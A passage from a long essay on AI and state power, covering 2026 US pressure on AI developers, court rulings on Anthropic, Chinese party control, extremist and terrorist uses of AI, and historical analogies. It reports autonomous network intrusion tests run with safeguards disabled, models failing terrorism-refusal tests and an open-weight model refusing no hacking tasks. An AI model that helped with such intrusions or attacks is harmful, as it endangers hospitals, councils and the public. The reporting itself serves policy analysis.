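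Trump's order told security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the agencies were then to design a framework under which a developer could ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to be covered. This moved the review of models away from the civilian office that had been doing it. Section 3(c) said that nothing in the order authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this clause the most important in the order. The legal website Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required licences anyway, because he would have needed a law authorising them and the order cited none.

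Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, barring foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more powerful model called Mythos 5. A company that cannot check every user's nationality can obey such an order only by withdrawing the model from everyone. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare.

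A report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. It adds that, given the government's quarrel with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether officials feared the model or disliked the company.

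The legal basis was also weak. As an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains, the Commerce Department itself had taken the view that merely being able to get technology does not count as receiving it, and a model's future answers do not exist yet. The department could instead have put the model on its list of controlled goods. But the category that would have covered AI models came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

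The restrictions also hurt the security agencies. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agency technology leaders were already complaining in early June that they had no clear direction from the White House on how to obtain and use Mythos. Later that month, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the government's codebreakers could no longer use the model.

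OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI had no comparable public dispute with the Pentagon, so hostility toward Anthropic cannot explain everything the government did that month.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may read it or whether participating developers can still share their models with foreign governments. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on 27 August, described the NSA's key role in the new testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. *Uncovering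 the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release any information about it.

### When a voluntary review becomes a licence

De facto licensing means developers need approval in practice, although no law requires it. A developer might accept a voluntary review because it wants help finding flaws, which would not be licensing, or because it fears what officials would do if it refused.

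Suppose that a review delays a release by 30 days, and that a developer that skips the review has a probability p of having to withdraw its model for 19 days, as Anthropic did from 12 June to 1 July. Losing a day after release costs k times as much as losing a day before it, because customers have already built the model into their work. The developer should accept the review if

$$30 < 19\,p\,k$$

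If k is 10, the developer should accept a review whenever p is above about 16%. The government would rarely have to withdraw a model to make nearly every developer volunteer. These numbers are only an illustration. A review might overlap with a company's own tests and cause no delay, which would make it even easier to accept.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that June's events confirmed its prediction that the order would create involuntary licensing. The timing supports this, but the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export law and could have done so without the order. Stronger evidence would be whether a developer that declined the review was punished or released its model without penalty, but outsiders cannot check this because the participants' names are secret.

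### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond first. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the company had no access to a model once the military was running it, and by the end of the case the government had dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

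The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

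| | California court (27 August) | D.C. Circuit (25 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was there a real risk? | No articulable basis for expecting sabotage | Yes, with ample support |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
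| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The courts disagreed partly because one law refers to an "adversary" and the other to a "person." It is hard to call an American company an adversary for negotiating a contract, but it clearly meets the definition of a person. The Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit in September that Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic there because the two designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). However, the courts directly disagreed about motive.

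They also saw refusals differently. Lin discussed a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nobody suggested malice. Such an incident means little to a judge looking for sabotage, but it matters to one asking whether the military can rely on a supplier's product, even if everyone acted in good faith.

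Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but stopped it from enforcing Hegseth's ban on all other business with Anthropic. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November.

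### Leverage without unity

The events of 2026 are good evidence that the US government has strong leverage over AI developers. Within four months, it threatened one company's revenue, took that company's best models off the market and limited the release of a competitor's, without a new law from Congress. In Mann's terms, this looks like growing despotic power, because officials acted without the routine negotiation that legislation involves. The secret framework also helps disguise that power, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company or an official decided when to release a model.

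The same events are poor evidence that developers and the security state have already merged. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, sued and won one of its two cases. The government was also divided. The Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products while other agencies sought its new model, and parts of the NSA lost a tool they were using because of White House limits. Professional loyalties did not predict which side people took. Employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's competitors, filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, and so did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

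Conflict within a government can protect citizens because one agency may expose or obstruct another. But the conflict can also be temporary and result from haste. The agencies had never dealt with a model like Mythos, and a settled framework might give them a shared routine that outsiders would not see.

OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon shows a weakness in relying on companies to refuse. If five developers could each supply what the government wants, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, there would be a 67% chance that at least one agreed, compared with 20% for a single developer. Buying military AI from several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to corrupt the army, as Davidson suggests, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses on principle.

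That may be right. A company's executives are unelected, and a refusal that looks principled in one case could be self-interested or partisan in another. Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but she rejected the attempt to damage the company after it refused. A developer that refuses loses one customer if the government may only change suppliers, but very few developers will refuse if the government may also cut off their other customers.

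### Party and state in China

China's government can use most of the same channels, with fewer legal limits. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Communist Party rules call for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members. State bodies have taken small "golden shares" in technology companies. In 2021, for example, one bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

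Unlike the United States, China openly requires approval for many AI products. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register the chatbot with the internet regulator. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. The regulator's tests cover political content as well as safety. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, including any powerful system it uses only internally.

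The Chinese authorities have also tightened control over AI researchers, entrepreneurs and chip purchases. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met technology executives including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. Within weeks, the press reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees faced travel restrictions. Later that year officials discouraged companies from buying certain AI chips from the American company Nvidia, although many of the companies wanted them.

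In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, complied with export-control law. Five months later the US Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic. In each case a government applied trade law to a private AI company that it regarded as a national asset.

The important difference is that American companies can challenge their government more openly than Chinese companies can. Anthropic's executives criticised the government in the press, and a judge read out government officials' emails as evidence against them. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer suing the army and winning. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in October 2020. Within days they halted his company Ant Group's stock-market listing, and he largely disappeared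 from public view.

This does not mean that the party directs everything Chinese developers do. They compete fiercely, and several release the weights of their best models, after which the state cannot have exclusive control of those models. Outsiders know that the intelligence law exists but not how often agencies invoke it against AI companies. Chinese companies may comply so readily that agencies seldom need to invoke it.

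### Who should hold the technology

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a much closer merger in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence, because it could not protect its models from Chinese spies and no private chief executive should command something so powerful. He expected the United States to have a government AI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred of the best researchers working in a secure facility. Companies might take part as willing contractors, as Lockheed Martin does on military projects.

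He was right that security officials would become deeply involved. But as of late 2026 they had mostly restricted access to companies' models and had not gathered the researchers into a government project. His case also depends on the government being a safer owner than a company. Militaries have had centuries to develop rules for dangerous weapons, but those rules help only if the person at the top of the chain of command obeys the law. A single project would give that person the exclusive access to AI that Forethought warns about.

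Supporters of public ownership care more about democratic control than about beating China. They argue that shareholders and founders should not decide how to use a technology that could replace workers and soldiers, particularly one trained on the writing of millions of people who never agreed to it. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a public owner could refuse to race for profit.

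The Pentagon dispute complicates this view, because it was the elected government that wanted fewer limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Supporters of the view could reply that those limits belonged in law and that a private contract was always a weak safeguard. A public owner could also be independent of the president, as the Atomic Energy Commission partly was. The commission's history is only modestly reassuring, since secrecy kept most citizens from judging its work and presidents transferred the nuclear weapons to the armed forces anyway.

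Adam Thierer, a policy analyst known for his book *Permissionless Innovation*, opposes giving the government this kind of control. He thinks people should generally be free to develop a technology without prior approval, and that officials should deal with harms as they appear. The James Madison Institute adds that even a power to block AI models created with good intentions will pass to later administrations, which will use it for their own ends. The treatment of Anthropic makes that fear reasonable. But the government pressured the company without a licensing law, so declining to pass one does not remove the danger. Waiting for harm is also a poor strategy if the first serious harm could be irreversible.

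The remaining position is that the government should openly license the most powerful models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* objects that the present framework is "voluntary" in name only. A statute could define which models need approval, set a deadline for the decision and require written reasons that a developer could challenge in court. Under such a law, officials would have had to tell Anthropic in June which test its model had failed or admit that there was no test.

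In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court allowed states to review films before cinemas showed them, but only if the censor had to justify a ban and a court could decide quickly. Courts have not settled whether AI models count as speech, but similar rules for reviewing models before release would make it harder for a government to punish a company by delaying its model.

Even then, a test of hacking ability may have to stay secret, because publishing it could reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. Judges can examine secret evidence in private, but Yahoo's experience with PRISM suggests that companies find it hard to win under those conditions. Judges may also defer to the government whenever it invokes national security, as the majority in the D.C. Circuit largely did.

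Courts are also slow. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case, even after expediting it. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, those 200 days would bring as much progress as about five and a half years do now, and the court would be ruling on a model no longer in use.

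## What AI gives to radical movements and small armed groups

Government pressure on AI developers does little to stop someone who has already downloaded a model. A radical movement could use AI to win supporters, or to kill people and disrupt essential services. It could also take over a state that already has powerful AI. Winning supporters and carrying out attacks become easier as AI spreads beyond the states and companies that develop it. Taking over a state becomes more rewarding if AI does not spread, because the movement would then control AI that nobody else has.

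### Cheap weapons and costly ones

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but that when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because people could make muskets almost anywhere. Tanks, battleships and bombers had since favoured large industrial states. If atomic bombs had been as cheap as bicycles, he thought, they might have ended the centralised police state or plunged everyone back into barbarism. Because the bombs were so expensive, he expected two or three huge states to divide the world.

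Orwell admitted that his rule had exceptions, but Hariri and Wingender's finding that better-armed autocracies democratise less broadly supports it.

AI is hard to place in Orwell's scheme. Only a few companies and states can afford to train a frontier model, so in that respect it resembles a battleship. But a finished model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it for almost nothing. A group that downloads an open-weight model is in a similar position to the nations that Orwell said could get rifles "from one source or another", whether or not they could make them.

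Unlike a smuggled rifle, a downloaded model is soon overtaken by better ones, and its owner needs computing hardware to run many copies. Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and a state with a newer model and more hardware may well have an answer. AI should therefore help small groups most at tasks for which last year's model is good enough, such as writing propaganda or attacking a badly maintained computer network. States should benefit most in contests where the outcome depends on having the best model or running the most copies.

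### Printing, radio and mobile phones

Martin Luther and other early Protestant reformers wrote thousands of pamphlets against the papacy, and printers across central Europe reprinted them faster than the Church could respond. In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) tested how much the printing press contributed to the Reformation. Rich or well-educated cities might have been more likely both to acquire a press and to turn Protestant, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where printing began, as an instrument. Cities that had a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

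Distance from Mainz may have affected a city's religion in other ways, because Mainz is in Germany, where the Reformation started. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, also question whether reformers dominated the press elsewhere as they did in Germany in Luther's early years.

Rulers soon learned to use printing too. In 1525 Luther himself published a pamphlet urging the German princes to crush a peasant revolt, which they did. In 1557 the English crown gave a London guild a near-monopoly on printing and the power to search for illegal presses. By 1631 the French government was supporting a weekly newspaper, and its chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, contributed to it.

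Radio was easier for a government to control, because a few transmitters reached millions of people. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with strong and weak reception, which depended partly on terrain and distance from a transmitter. While the democratic government was broadcasting news favourable to itself, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where reception was strong. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and put Nazi propaganda on the air. By the election five weeks later, radio was increasing support for the Nazis. The party's vote rose from 33% in November 1932 to 44%, although violence against its opponents also contributed.

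Radio had hindered the Nazis' rise to power, but once they controlled the transmitters, they used it to consolidate that power. Broadcasts helped them recruit party members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The propaganda was most effective where antisemitism had historically been strong, and it backfired where antisemitism had been weak.

Mobile phones let people talk to one another without going through a broadcaster, which might help rebels. In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometres across and checked which had mobile coverage in 2007 and which had deadly organised violence in 2008. About 37% had coverage, and 3.3% had violence. In an otherwise average square without coverage, the chance of violence was about 1%. Coverage raised it by about half a percentage point in their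 basic model, and by one to three points in models that allowed for differences between countries.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach also followed the same squares for three years, which removes the influence of permanent features such as mountains. Gaining phone coverage raised the chance of violence by about 1.2 percentage points. They argue that phones help rebels coordinate attacks over long distances and check that members are doing their part.

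In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) found the opposite in Iraq. They combined the locations and starting dates of 2,416 phone towers with reports of about 169,000 insurgent attacks between 2004 and 2009. Some towers brought coverage to new areas, while others only added capacity where phones already worked. Violence fell only around the towers that brought new coverage, by about 40% of the average level there. If companies had been building towers wherever security was about to improve, violence should have fallen around both kinds.

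This could be because the army intercepted insurgents' calls, or because residents used their new phones to report insurgents in private. Intercepting a commander's calls should reduce violence throughout the district where his men operate, and no more near a new tower than elsewhere. Violence also fell close to the towers, so Shapiro and Weidmann think tips from residents were important.

The insurgents in Iraq seem to have misjudged this. They attacked water and electricity networks but left the phone network alone, and even threatened companies that were slow to build towers. The Taliban in Afghanistan, by contrast, ordered companies to switch off their towers at night so that villagers could not report Taliban fighters. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, trace such differences to two competing effects of phones, which help rebels organise but also help civilians inform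 on them.

Whether phones help rebels or governments more may depend on the state. Shapiro and Weidmann suggest that many African governments could not act on the tips they received, whereas the Iraqi government had American help. They also doubt the African data, because news of violence travels more easily from places with phones. They conclude that phones probably do increase violence in Africa, but by substantially less than estimated. Pierskalla and Hollenbach had anticipated this objection. They found a weaker effect far from capital cities, where missing reports should have made it look stronger.

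Insurgents can also obstruct informers. In Basra they flooded a British telephone hotline with false calls, according to *Information and Communication Technologies, Wartime Informing, and Insurgent Violence*. On some days the line received about 1,200 false calls for every five genuine tips, but the tips seem to have reduced some kinds of violence.

As with social media in the early 2010s, a medium that helps challengers at first can help rulers later. AI resembles radio when most people use chatbots run by a few companies, which a government can pressure, and it resembles printing when anyone can run an open-weight model. AI might also give challengers less time before a state adapts. The English crown gave the guild its monopoly about 80 years after William Caxton set up the country's first press in 1476, but a government with its own AI researchers might adapt within months.

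### Recruiting with chatbots

A chatbot can adapt its argument to each person and keep talking for weeks. Nazi broadcasts had to give every listener the same message, which is partly why they backfired in some places. Suppose a movement uses a chatbot to hold a million conversations, and one in 10,000 produces an active recruit. The movement gains 100 people, which is enough for a dangerous armed cell but too few to matter in a national election.

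The conversations also expose the movement. If one person in 100 reports the chatbot, the police receive 10,000 reports, and some of them may lead to its operators. The movement could respond by sending the police false reports, as the insurgents in Basra did, and use AI to make them convincing. The police could use AI to separate the real reports from the false ones. The side with the better model, usually the state, would have an advantage.

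AI can also talk people out of extreme beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But these people had agreed to take part in an experiment, whereas a committed extremist could ignore such a chatbot or choose one that agreed with him.

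### The limits of money and scientists

Killing many people takes far fewer supporters than winning an election. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to do both. In 1990 its leader, Shoko Asahara, and 24 of his followers ran for parliament, and all lost. The cult was already turning to violence, and it later spent heavily on weapons. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, probably hundreds of millions of dollars in assets, and recruits with university training in chemistry, biology and medicine.

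The cult tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease or toxins in and around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. It did succeed in making the nerve agent sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Thousands more were injured or sought treatment. The cult intended far more deaths than this, and *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes it as seeking weapons that would kill nearly all humans.

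Scientists learn much of their practical skill by working beside someone who already has it, and Aum could not buy that experience. Asahara valued loyalty above competence, and his followers had good reason to fear telling him that a project was failing. A capable AI might supply some of the missing expertise and point out mistakes that followers might hide. It would not give the cult manual skill or reliable equipment, and a leader who punished bad news might ignore the AI as well.

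Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple procedures that a small group with ordinary education could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen expects people to find some eventually and thinks superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He admits that this belief rests largely on scientific intuition. He also points out that whether a procedure is catastrophic depends on the defences at the time. For example, a disease that would devastate one population might do little harm to an immune one.

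### A biology trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group, which was not a significant difference.

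The AI group did slightly better on most of the tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have somewhat reduced these beginners' chance of success, or more than doubled it.

The trial is good evidence that chatbots in 2025 did not turn beginners into competent biologists. It is much weaker evidence about the danger in late 2026, because the models have improved a great deal since 2025. It also provides little evidence about a group like Aum, whose members already had scientific training and needed help with particular problems.

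### Hacking

Hacking requires no laboratory, so AI can do far more of the work. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had the network's security design reviewed and deliberately left no way in, so the models had to find their own.

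OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network without human help in all 12 attempts. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last attempt, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

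If the true success rate were 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The test conditions create more important uncertainty. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the AI a head start. A real company might notice the intruder within five hours and shut it out. But many hospitals and town councils have weaker networks than Zero Energy and nobody monitoring them at night.

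A small group could not easily get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but it could wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In July the AI Security Institute had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the lag holds, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could be free to download by about the middle of 2027. The institute warned that its estimate could not show whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

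Safeguards matter little once a model is on someone's own computer, because the owner can remove them. Some open-weight models have almost none. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks that researchers gave it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users.

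The lag gives defenders some time. If the people who maintain important software get the best models, they can repair flaws before open-weight models can find them. But publishing a repair also reveals the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

In April 2017 someone published a hacking tool stolen from the NSA, a month after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it exploited. In May North Korean hackers used the tool to spread a program called WannaCry, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, largely because they had not installed the fix. AI could let a small group do similar damage without a stolen tool.

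A cyberattack could cause great suffering without giving the group behind it any political power. A state that loses its hospital computers for a week still has its police and army, and its citizens may support it more strongly. Hacking threatens a government more if the attackers can disable its communications during an uprising or a disputed election, when a few hours could decide who wins, though somebody must still be ready to take over.

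### Extremist use in 2025 and 2026

Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, already uses AI in combat and day-to-day operations. This matters more than a single attacker consulting a chatbot, because an organisation can teach its members what works.

In January 2025 an American soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it. In May a man who believed that people should not have children bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Investigators said he had asked an AI program about explosives. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, describes the August 2026 arrest of a Montreal teenager whom police suspected of planning an extremist attack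 on a school. Police alleged that AI might have played a part in the planning.

These cases show that attackers use AI, but not that they needed it. People planning attacks have used search engines for decades, and investigators may now find chatbot records simply because so many people use chatbots. To show that AI made a difference, investigators would need evidence that it solved a problem the attacker could not otherwise have solved. Companies may have stopped other attackers by refusing to help them, but those cases seldom become public.

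Refusals are unreliable, however. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes tests by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to counter terrorists' use of the internet. Three in five models failed. A failure may only mean that a model provided information that was already easy to find, so the figure does not measure how much more dangerous the models make a terrorist.

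### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Even a very small proportion of dangerous people becomes a problem if enough people can build a weapon capable of causing a catastrophe. Suppose one in a million of those able to build it would try to use it in a given year. If 1,000 people could build it, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be about 0.1%. If a million could, the chance would be about 63%. If 100 million could, there would be about 100 attempts a year on average. Not every attempt would succeed, as Aum's record shows, but better AI could raise both the number of people able to try and their chance of success.

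*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The paper hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent their citizens from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives.

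If a new technology let small groups cause mass destruction, Bostrom thought extremely effective preventive policing might be the only adequate defence. He imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI analysed the recordings and alerted human officers to suspicious behaviour. He did not recommend building this system at the time and acknowledged that it could help a despot, but he argued that it might be worth the risk if the alternative were the destruction of civilisation.

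Fear of small groups can therefore strengthen the state well before any group causes a catastrophe. Officials cite the danger to justify watching more people and, as the US government did in 2026, limiting who can use the best models. Citizens, journalists and opposition parties then have weaker AI than the government, and less privacy in which to organise against it. Neither an attack nor the absence of one gives officials a reason to relax the controls, because they can say after an attack that the measures did not go far enough, and otherwise that the measures worked.

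Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues that the weapons that make more surveillance seem necessary also weaken the states that would have to carry it out. Torres concludes that the only plausible solution is a world government run by a friendly superintelligence. This would remove the danger of weak states, but nobody could resist the superintelligence if it turned out to be unfriendly, so its design would have to be right the first time.

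Critics can also point to Aum, because the Japanese police already had information about it. Neighbours and former members had complained about the cult for years, and on 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin by-products near its compound. The police eventually planned a raid for 22 March, but the cult attacked the subway two days earlier. If the police had acted sooner on this ordinary evidence, they might have prevented the attack without watching the rest of the population. However, an attacker who worked alone with an AI would leave fewer witnesses, so this defence may weaken as groups get smaller.

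Surveillance of everyone would also produce an enormous number of false alarms, because would-be mass killers are even rarer than protest organisers. Bostrom's hypothesis that some possible technology would, by default, devastate civilisation is also hard to test. A century without discovering such a technology would not show that none is possible, and discovering one might leave no survivors to learn from it. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to prepare, but a poor basis for measures that would be dangerous if it were false.

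Japan's response to Aum was fairly restrained. In 1997 an official commission refused to ban the cult under a law against subversive organisations, because it no longer considered the cult an imminent danger. In 1999 parliament passed a law that let the authorities inspect groups that had already committed indiscriminate mass murder. The authorities must justify renewing the surveillance every three years, and they have renewed it repeatedly. Fear therefore does not always lead to mass surveillance, at least when the attackers belong to a group the police can identify. A catastrophe that killed thousands of times as many people would put much more pressure on a legislature.

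Governments can also reduce the danger without watching people or restricting AI. Hospitals can keep backups and paper procedures, software makers can release security fixes faster, and health services can detect outbreaks earlier and stockpile protective equipment. These measures protect against accidents and hostile states as well as terrorists, and they give officials little power over anyone. They would not be enough against a weapon for which no defence existed.

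### Taking over a state that already has AI

A movement does not need to develop its own AI if it can take over a government that has it. The Nazis' best result in a free election was 37%, in July 1932, and their vote was falling when President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor. The conservative politicians who had arranged the appointment expected to control him. But the appointment gave the Nazis a radio network that a previous government had brought under central control, and command of the police in Prussia, Germany's largest state. Within weeks, Hermann Göring had added about 50,000 auxiliary policemen, most of them from Nazi paramilitary groups.

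In a close election, persuasion can matter a great deal even if it changes few minds. A party with 48% of a two-party vote could win by converting about one in 25 of the other party's voters. A chatbot might manage this even if it were poor at recruiting terrorists, although the other party would have chatbots too. The winner would control any surveillance systems, hacking tools and automated forces that the previous government had acquired.

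Force can also work, even for a movement with much less advanced weapons. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 after the American-backed army collapsed. They inherited databases of fingerprints, photographs and iris scans that foreign governments had helped to build, and Human Rights Watch warned in 2022 that they could use this data to find people who had worked for the old government. They had more trouble taking over the air force, because many Afghan pilots had flown their aircraft abroad and American troops had disabled dozens more before leaving.

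Aircraft were harder to take over than data because they depended on pilots and mechanics who could leave. AI systems would be more like data if they could maintain themselves and ran on computers inside the country, where no foreign supplier could cut them off.

New rulers have also had to win over government staff. When the Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in November 1917, many civil servants went on strike, and officials at the State Bank refused to hand over money. The Bolsheviks needed armed men to get the money and took months to bring the ministries fully under control. A movement that captured a government run mostly by AI might meet no such resistance and could start issuing orders on its first day.

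AI that followed the law might refuse to serve a movement that had seized power by force, if the movement could not retrain it. It would probably obey a movement that had won an election, at least until the new government broke the law. Limits on what any government may do with AI therefore have to be in place before a dangerous movement wins. Politicians in office rarely want to restrict themselves, but some may agree to such limits if they think seriously about who could replace them.

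## Whether companies or new institutions could displace the state

A state can lose power even if no radical movement captures it. A company might take over its defining functions while its ministries and elections continue, or the state might shrink because it cannot keep up with the society it governs. People might also deliberately replace it with institutions they think are better suited to advanced AI.

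### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson describe liberty as a balance between the power of the state and that of society. The state must be strong enough to keep order and protect rights, and society must be strong enough to stop the state from abusing its power. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. A state that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan", and people may have to rely on clans or militias for protection. Free societies stay in the corridor between the two only while state and society keep adapting to each other.

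*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AI as capable as skilled professionals could push a society out of the corridor between despotism and a state too weak to govern, on either side. A government that used it for surveillance and enforcement could become despotic. If companies, citizens and criminals adopted it faster than the government did, officials might lose track of what people were doing and be unable to enforce the law.

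In this theory, what matters is how much power the state and society gain relative to each other. Suppose, for illustration, that the two start out equal and that people stay free as long as neither becomes more than twice as powerful as the other. The balance would not change if AI made both ten times as powerful, but if it made the state ten times as powerful and society only three times, the state would be over three times as powerful as society and freedom would be lost. Even a temporary gap could do lasting harm if the stronger side used it to hold the other back.

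Nobody can measure power this way, so the theory is hard to test. Almost any collapse of freedom can look afterwards like a departure from the corridor.

### Officials, agencies and elections

Bullock and Krier's paper with Samuel Hammond traces these dangers through three levels of government. The lowest is the individual decision, such as whether to audit a tax return. US tax authorities audit many low-paid workers who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for rule-based software to check. Black single mothers are especially likely to be audited. More capable AI could take people's circumstances into account and examine the complicated returns of the rich.

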